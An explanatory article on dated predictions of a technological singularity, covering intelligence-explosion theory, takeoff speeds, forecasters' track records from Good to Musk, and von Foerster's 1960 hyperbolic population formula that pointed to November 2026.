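# Predictions of a technological singularity in the 2020s: the timetable and the case for a near-vertical takeoff

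## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical progress becomes so fast that people can no longer rely on earlier expectations about human affairs. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence will bring it about, because once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, human thought would no longer limit the pace of progress. People have predicted dates for a singularity since the 1960s, and several of those dates fall in the 2020s, though they do not always refer to the same event. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on the risks of AI, notes that writers have used the word inconsistently and that AI safety researchers now mostly avoid it.

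### Three meanings of one word

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a formula sends a quantity to infinity. Applied to technology, this means that a curve of capability against time has a vertical asymptote, so capability grows past any finite level before a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the word only in this sense, and he is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must fail before that point, and Ord suggests reading formulas about AI the same way. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls the infinite case a "strong" singularity and uses "weak" singularity to mean machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence.

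An older meaning concerns prediction. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam gives this one sentence and doesn't specify a date or mechanism.

The mechanism came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a 1983 magazine column as his first use of the idea in print. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, that this intelligence would then drive progress, and that our models of the world would be useless from that point on. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge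 considered superhuman intellect the essential part of the singularity, and thought that without it we would just get more technical riches than we could absorb.

Vinge argues for the horizon by analogy with animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that minds able to run those experiments much faster than we do would open a gap as wide as the one between us and other animals. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) makes the claim sharper by arguing that you could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves only if you played at its level. I think this is less of a problem for forecasters than it sounds, because someone who cannot predict individual moves can still predict who will win.

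The third meaning is a feedback loop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (which Ord and others date to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and people now call the loop recursive self-improvement. Ord applies that term even where humans still do almost all of the research, whereas in Good's version they do none, so the term alone doesn't specify how much of the work humans still do.

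A machine that can design a slightly better machine starts a runaway only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compares meeting this condition to a nuclear chain reaction going critical. Good's argument does not settle whether the condition would be met or how long each round of improvement would take.

The three meanings can come apart. Ord sketches an explosion that levels off:

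- Human researchers begin by improving AI at a steady exponential rate.
- AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement takes less time, and the growth rate climbs.
- The rounds reach some minimum length, because training a model or running an experiment takes time whoever does it. Growth is now exponential again, only much faster.
- Capability nears a ceiling and flattens.

Nothing in this account goes to infinity, so there is no mathematical singularity. But if the limit on machine intelligence is high, machines end up far beyond humans, which is all that Good described and probably enough for Vinge's horizon too. If the limit is low, the explosion could stop well short of that. Ord mentions gaps in training data and flaws inherited from the starting system as possible reasons for a low limit.

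A measure can also go to infinity without a singularity. For example, if a system's accuracy on some set of tasks reaches 100%, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

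A singularity could also occur without recursive self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement gets going.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century includes superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Yudkowsky had objected to combining these ideas in 2007, writing that their modest versions support each other but their strong versions conflict. For example, extending the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after that point and Good's claim that progress would speed up there. Extrapolating the trend can at most give a date for the arrival of such AI.

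### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage doubles whenever the quantity does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose one quantity of each kind starts at 100 and grows at first by 10 a year, with the exponential one compounding continuously at 10%.

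| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and the infinite series of doublings takes ten years in total. The exponential quantity keeps growing but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Halfway to the singularity, the two differ by only about a fifth, which noisy data could easily hide.

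Ord retells a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that works like the last column. In the model, AI supplies all the labour behind faster chips, so each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the waits are two years, one year, six months and so on, chip speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

Ord objects that the time between improvements cannot shrink to zero. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. Growth can still be faster than any exponential without having a vertical asymptote, and Ord regards this as the default for AI that improves AI. So a growth rate that climbs from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% would be startling, but it would not show that a mathematical singularity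 lay ahead.

Whether AI progress is exponential also depends on the unit of measurement, and intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating scale, but the same progress looks exponential when plotted as their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord shows, however, that a true asymptote remains when a scale is replaced by its logarithm.

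### Takeoff and its speed

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. A vertical takeoff lasts about a year or less, so it looks like a vertical line on a chart that covers several decades. It is also called fast takeoff, hard takeoff or "FOOM". Vinge imagined something quicker when he wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine.

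A takeoff's speed is separate from its smoothness, and labels such as "slow takeoff" mislead newcomers. According to AISafety.info, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" but also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. He expects continuous change that ends in hyperbolic growth. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated FOOM at length, both expect very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky argued that it would come from a sudden jump by one local, self-improving system, while Hanson argued for a more gradual process spread across many systems.

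How fast a takeoff could be depends partly on which technologies have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need better chip designs, and those that need better chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays because each new round requires only training a new model. Building new chip factories takes the longest. A takeoff of under a year would presumably have to rely mostly on better software.

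### Which milestone, and which kind of date

Forecasters now prefer a ladder of defined milestones to the single word "singularity". The most detailed ladder comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its main rungs, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), are these:

- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. In the wording of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
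- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that can do all AI research, including the choice of which experiments to run, as well as the best human researcher.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so in effect able to automate white-collar work.
- Superintelligence: AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

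The gaps between milestones might last weeks or decades. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three. His model had given 26% and 43%, but he raised both based on his own judgement. An Automated Coder need not match humans outside programming, so these periods start before takeoff proper. On his numbers, the chance of a vertical takeoff should therefore be somewhat higher than 30%.

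Two people can therefore name the same year and still disagree, because they are predicting different milestones. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of an Automated Coder by mid-2028. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level general AI by 2028, which requires much more than programming. Small changes of wording can also move a date by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation.

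It also matters whether a forecast date is a median or a mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, and the mode is the single most likely year. Suppose she gives 15% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030. Real forecasts in this field have the same lopsided shape, because an event can come only a few years early but many decades late. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding had its 10% point in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90% point in 2085.

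Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* is a well-known case of the mix-up. By the time it came out, his median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and changing the date would have been annoying.

Many forecasts also depend on an unstated condition, that nobody deliberately slows the work down. Extrapolations of computing power and test scores assume that companies keep building. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a singularity by 2030 on that condition, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030, her overall figure is 42%. Vinge thought the condition hardly mattered, because automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. By September 2026, however, leaders of AI companies were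 discussing a slowdown. Telling the Future, a forecaster's newsletter, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower improvement of AI models and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had seconded him.

### When it would happen, and whether it can

In the same 1993 essay, Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, he wrote, the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress would stall before anything "woke up". He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

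Predictions of when takeoff will begin and how fast it will be can vary independently. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion dies out, and superintelligence comes only after computing power has grown. Someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 but no explosion after it. The project's model links early dates with fast takeoffs, but Kokotajlo partly suspects that a late arrival would bring an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

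Rising test scores are evidence mainly about when AI can take over AI research. Whether that research then accelerates depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, and the scores do not measure how hard ideas are to find.

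## Dated predictions by individuals and their record

I. J. Good predicted when an intelligent machine would arrive at least four times. Luke Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts for a 2016 study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named a single year, 1978, and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965, in the sentence people usually quote, he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10".

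Good's 1962 plan began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times more money would bring it to the level of a human baby, and spending a little more would bring it to that of a baby Newton, which people could then educate and set to work designing its successor. But nobody knew how far 1962 computers were from the intelligence of a lizard, and Good called his predicted year a guess.

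### Dates from hardware and dates from a plan

Vinge based his prediction on the steady, measurable improvement of computer hardware. In his 1993 essay, he first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive during the next thirty years, so by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge then gave specific years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

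Vinge thought a hardware stall might prevent a singularity. Such a stall would have begun to show in the early 2000s, as engineers failed to automate increasingly complex design work. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) kept his range of dates and judged that hardware was still following the path projected by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so his forecast assumes that no disaster comes first.

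In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. This kind of reasoning gives a date for hardware as powerful as a brain, but the software could take longer, as Vinge expected it would, with "lots of false starts".

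*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target for a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself until it is far above it. Yudkowsky would have preferred 2005. He warned that the target was "not the most likely date". It was his deadline for building the AI before nanotechnology became able to destroy everyone.

In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast that his own team's AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes this alongside his 1999 guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The essay deliberately selects his bad predictions. It notes that he was only about twenty in 1999 and has since disavowed his work from before 2003.

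Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, made two dated predictions that people often confuse. The first is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it will be unable to tell it from a person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, give this as an example of a prediction that can be checked without rewording. The second is that the singularity will come in 2045, a date he gave in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He bases both on his law of accelerating growth in technology. According to *Technological singularity*, an archived Wikipedia article, he expects superhuman AI around the time the world's computers overtake human brains in computing power.

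### Dates from the AI industry

Since 2024 the best-known dates have come from people who run or have worked at AI companies, and these dates are much closer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the job of an AI researcher, and he got the year by extending trends in computing power and algorithms.

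Sam Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and three thousand would be late 2032. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already started.

Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that "powerful AI" could come "as early as 2026" or take much longer. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. He gave no argument for the year, because the essay was about what such AI might do.

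Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, made the boldest predictions. A post attributed to him from January 2026 reads "2026 is the year of the Singularity". That week, LaPresse (2026), a news agency, quoted him as saying that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Later in January he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026 (Umeh, 2026, *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*). At the end of the month, amid excitement about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he commented, "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

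| Who | When said | Event | Date given | Reasons given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Scale up from a lizard-level machine | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably before the end of the twentieth century | Judgement | Failed |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | Judgement | Failed |
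| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend, several possible routes | Open until the end of 2030 |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superhuman AI | First third of this century | Brain estimates and hardware growth | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Seed AI | Target of 2010, ideally 2005 | Deadline for beating nanotechnology | Target missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | His team's AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | His own design for an AI | Failed |
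| Kurzweil | By 2012 | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Accelerating growth of technology | Open; depends on the form of the test |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Accelerating growth of technology | Open |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI able to do an AI researcher's job | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | Trends in computing and algorithms | Open |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" | Deep learning keeps improving with scale | Open, with no firm end |
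| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | "As early as 2026", or much later | None in the essay | Cannot fail as worded |
| Musk | January 2026 | "The Singularity" | 2026 | Better algorithms, chips and data | Depends on the definition |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI surpasses human intelligence | As early as 2026 | None reported | Not shown, but the wording allows later dates |

### Scoring them

All of Good's dates and all of Yudkowsky's early ones have passed. Vinge's "thirty years" have also passed, though his range has four years left. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster calculated that the world's population would become infinite in November 2026, and that date has passed too.

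These failures are easy to score because the machines of the time fell far short of the predictions. In 2000 it was clear that no ultraintelligent machine existed, even without a precise definition of one. Definitions matter much more once machines get close. For example, the Turing test has no agreed length or panel of judges, so a program could fool members of the public for five minutes and still fail a two-hour interview with experts. People could therefore disagree about whether Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has come true, even though it is one of the clearest on the list.

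Aschenbrenner's event is easier to judge, since one could check whether a leading company still needs people to do its AI research. Amodei also describes his event in some detail, but no outcome could prove his date wrong, because he said only that powerful AI could appear by the end of 2026. A forecaster who gave that a 5% chance could have written the same sentence as one who gave it 40%. Altman's "possible" has the same problem, and his "a few thousand" days covers a range of several years.

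Armstrong and Sotala recommend that you turn a vague prediction into one that observations could refute, and take care not to make it stronger or weaker than its author meant. For Musk's post there are several ways to do this:

- It could mean that AI surpasses human intelligence in 2026, which is closest to what he said in Davos. That would be true if, by 31 December, some system did better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Good results on a set of tests wouldn't be enough. No publicly known system meets this standard.
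- It could mean that an intelligence explosion in Good's sense begins in 2026. If people still did or directed much of the research, this would be false. Outsiders would need records from inside the companies to tell.
- It could mean that we pass a point of no return, as the event horizon comparison suggests. But someone who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the horizon. Nothing that happens in 2026 could refute this version, and only people looking back much later could confirm it.
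- It could mean that AI is growing exponentially, which LaPresse reports him saying as well. That would not single out 2026, because exponential growth looks the same in every year.

Musk's other forecasts fit badly with the stronger readings. He expects work to become optional in 10 to 20 years, as Rogelberg (2026) reported the same month in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. He also aims to make millions of Optimus robots a year. If the singularity in Vinge's sense arrived in 2026, nobody could usefully predict the labour market of 2040 or plan a robot factory's output. So Musk probably means the start of a long process, in which case we can learn very little about 2026 from the post.

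### What such predictions have in common

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 published predictions about AI, the earliest from 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of them to one year. He took the middle of a range, the year for which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, since such cases were few and split about evenly between the two. He attributed 62 of the 95 predictions to experts and 33 to journalists, writers and amateurs.

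Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. In its strict form, the law says that people predict AI will arrive at the very end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after expected death, about 18% would fall in that window, so the data give the strict form little support.

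The 22% doesn't test the looser claim that people place the event somewhere within their own lifetime. Anyone under about 55 who says "in twenty years" fits that claim, whether or not they wish to be rescued. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who died in 2016, said in 1961, at the age of 33, that machines might surpass us "within our lifetime".

Kurzweil seems to fit the strict law. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025, not Amodei's essay of the same name) quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that from 2029 a diligent person would gain at least a year of life expectancy for every year lived. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will turn 81 in 2029. But he could want that date to be right and still have good reasons for predicting it.

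The other pattern, that people tend to predict AI in about twenty years, held up better. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). A common explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their career. In 1959, 1962 and 1970, Good guessed that AI was 20, 16 and 24 years away. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering among experts weak evidence of a bias. They were more troubled that the non-expert predictions and the 15 predictions that had already failed had almost the same spread as the experts'. They concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing.

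The research group AI Impacts later edited the data, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* confirms that predictions made before and after 2000 were for similar numbers of years ahead. But the sample has problems, and the predicted date depends heavily on who made the prediction. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median of 2033 for researchers working on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in the collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts worked with an institute co-founded by Yudkowsky, one of those futurists. The cluster at twenty years may partly reflect one community's beliefs.

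The industry's dates don't follow this pattern. Aschenbrenner's was about three years ahead, Amodei's earliest was two, and Musk's was less than one. Nobody trying to avoid being caught out would pick a date that close, so any bias in these dates must have another cause.

### Whether past failures count against a new date

The first superhuman machine can arrive only once, so whether it arrives in 2028 or 2128, every predicted date that has come due by 2026 will have failed. Because we'd expect an unbroken run of failures in either case, the run doesn't show that the next date will fail too, although sceptics often argue that it does.

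The 61 full years that have passed since 1965 without an ultraintelligent machine are still some evidence. If you knew nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, would give a 1 in 63 chance of one arriving in the next year and about 6% for the four years to the end of 2030. That is a reasonable starting point, but the rule treats every year alike and ignores what machines can do now, so you can't use it to work out how far their current abilities should change the estimate.

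The run of failures is also shorter than people tend to think. Muehlhauser examined the view that AI has gone through repeated waves of hype, and found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some of that optimism was real. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer didn't beat the champion until 1997. However, one of the best-known quotations, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", may not be genuine. Minsky denied having said it, and the 1970 magazine article it comes from gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

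Not everyone in the field shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s focused mostly on programs for narrow commercial uses. The collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The history therefore looks more like one badly overconfident generation followed by a long period in which researchers tried not to repeat the mistake.

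A failed date is most useful as evidence about the method used to predict it. Armstrong and Sotala divide the work of reaching AI into "grind", which takes money and effort, and "insight", which takes ideas nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at predicting grind but very bad at predicting insight. Basing a date on hardware growth treats AI as grind, so the prediction fails if a missing idea turns out to be necessary. This criticism applies to Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil, and could apply to Aschenbrenner.

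Yudkowsky's dates failed for a different reason. He expected a small team with the right design to succeed using little computing power. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out that later progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data. His record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on a small team finding a brilliant design, but it has much less bearing on forecasts based on measured trends in large models, even if they also name a year in the near future.

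The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best early sceptic, worked in the same way. In 1965 he argued that the AI techniques of his day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus looked at how the programs worked and explained what they lacked. His case was strong because it was about those techniques, so anyone who reuses it has to show that today's systems have the same faults.

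Ignoring a forecast is different from betting against it. Suppose you give superintelligence a 20% chance by 2030, and someone who always says "soon" says it again. He would have said so in any case, so your estimate should stay at 20%. To lower it, you'd need a reason to think that people say "soon" more often when the event is far away.

Wider ranges are easier to justify. Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions that tend to make expert judgement good. The most important is quick feedback on earlier guesses, which people who predict AI have hardly ever had. In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than unaided judgement. Someone who says "2027" on instinct should therefore probably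 say "2027 to 2060", which makes the early date less likely without ruling it out. New evidence should also move the range, and Paul Christiano was among several people who changed their dates in November 2026.

### The interests of people who run companies

Musk is the only person on the list who has had plenty of feedback on his predictions. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026), he claimed every year from 2019 to 2025 that Tesla would deliver self-driving by the end of that year, and it never did. This is stronger evidence against his 2026 date than Good's errors are, because it shows the same person missing the same kind of deadline seven times without adjusting. Electrek, a harsh critic of Musk, contrasts his talk of AGI and the singularity with a Tesla business it describes as deteriorating, and a company with falling sales benefits if investors think about the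 singularity instead.

Amodei and Altman have a similar interest. A company that seems three years from superintelligence can raise more money and hire better people than one that seems thirty years away. An urgent deadline also helps a charity raise money, and Yudkowsky hoped in 1999 to win over rich people in Silicon Valley.

Some of these leaders also want AI to slow down, as Amodei and Altman both said in September 2026, and people often cite this as evidence that the near dates aren't just a sales pitch. I think it is modest evidence that they believe what they say, because a leading company risks little by asking everyone to slow down together, and warning that your product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises it. A company that slowed down alone while its rivals carried on would be more convincing. Even that would only show that its leaders were sincere, and sincere predictions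 can be wrong, as Good's was about 1978.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest separating a prediction from its speaker by asking whether it would be just as convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury. Musk's post would not be convincing at all, since it contains no argument. Aschenbrenner's essay would be almost as convincing, because anyone can check the trends he extended. Amodei's and Altman's predictions are harder to judge this way, since both men see models months before the public does and may know something others can't yet check.

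## Dates from long-run growth curves

A historical trend gives a date for a singularity only once someone has chosen a formula to extend it. Since 1960, several people have fitted hyperbolic formulas to world population and world output and calculated the year in which the curve becomes infinite.

### How a fitted curve gives a date

Take a quantity x that grows according to

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^e. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises with x.

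To find the date, collect the x terms on one side and integrate from a starting value x0 at time t0:

1/x^e = 1/x0^e − e·k·(t − t0)

The right-hand side falls in a straight line, so it must reach zero, and x is infinite when it does. That happens at

t = t0 + 1/(e·k·x0^e)

Since k·x0^e is the growth rate at the start, the wait is 1 divided by the product of e and that rate. Something now growing at 3% a year becomes infinite in about 33 years if e = 1, and in about 333 years if e = 0.1.

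For any positive e, however small, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took (half when e = 1, about 93% when e = 0.1), so the doubling times add up to a finite total.

The date is therefore very sensitive to e, which is hard to measure. (Models of AI research use the same mathematics, with the quality of AI software in place of x.)

### The formula for world population

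The best-known example is *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper on human population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. They started from the usual model of a population in a limited space, where crowding slows growth and numbers level off in an S-shaped curve. This model works for fruit flies in milk bottles. But humans communicate, and they thought a larger human population might cooperate better and so protect itself better against nature. Growth per person would then rise with population, which is the condition e > 0.

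They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula for the number of people N in year t:

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the general equation, this makes e about 1.01. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way. That date is around 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday.

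| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

One day before the end, the formula gives about 62 trillion people.

In 1962, the statistician Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast for 2026 would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Demographers also pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is the same kind of objection as Ord's about the minimum time between improvements in AI. It shows that the curve had to fail before the predicted date, but it doesn't show when it would fail.

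Dorn was wrong about the speed. Stuart Umpleby, who lists the follow-up papers on his website, published one himself in 1987, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The Week reports that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, but the mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. The answer depends on which population estimates you use.

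In the mid-1970s, annual population growth fell below the rate needed to stay on the curve, nearly twenty years before the population itself fell behind. That rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 3.6% in 1999 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and had fallen to about 1.3% by 1999 and below 1% by 2020. So a quantity can stay on a hyperbolic curve long after the mechanism behind the curve has stopped working.

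The link between better living conditions and more people ended. The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today, a demographer told the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. IBTimes UK lists the usual reasons: easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, city life, and changes in what families wanted. Von Foerster and his co-authors had assumed a more capable population would keep growing faster, but people used their new capabilities partly to have fewer children.

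Von Foerster and colleagues had also asked for this, ending their paper with a proposal that humanity cut its birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. It's hard to tell how seriously they meant any of it. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern describes von Foerster as a trained magician who never broke character and once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

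It was already clear before the date arrived that the formula had failed. On the day, the economist Javier Birchenall called the paper a provocative warning about exceptional growth, and the demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead (both in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026)). Researchers marked the occasion with a conference in Vienna. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), they debated whether warnings of catastrophe, including AI catastrophe, help to prevent it or make things worse.

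### How loosely the data fix the date

The error of five and a half years covers only the scatter of the data around one formula. A later date fits almost as well if you also raise the exponent. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, cites a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as singularity years and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Their own paper, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, gives 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and economic indices. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit.

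The choice of period matters even more. Yakovenko, who has better data than von Foerster's team, finds that population followed a much slower curve until about 1700, one that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Only the data from 1700 to 2000 fit a hyperbola heading for 2030, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Someone who fitted the whole record in 1700 would therefore have missed the 2030 date by about eleven centuries. This contradicts the claim by von Foerster's team that Charlemagne could have predicted their 2026 doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

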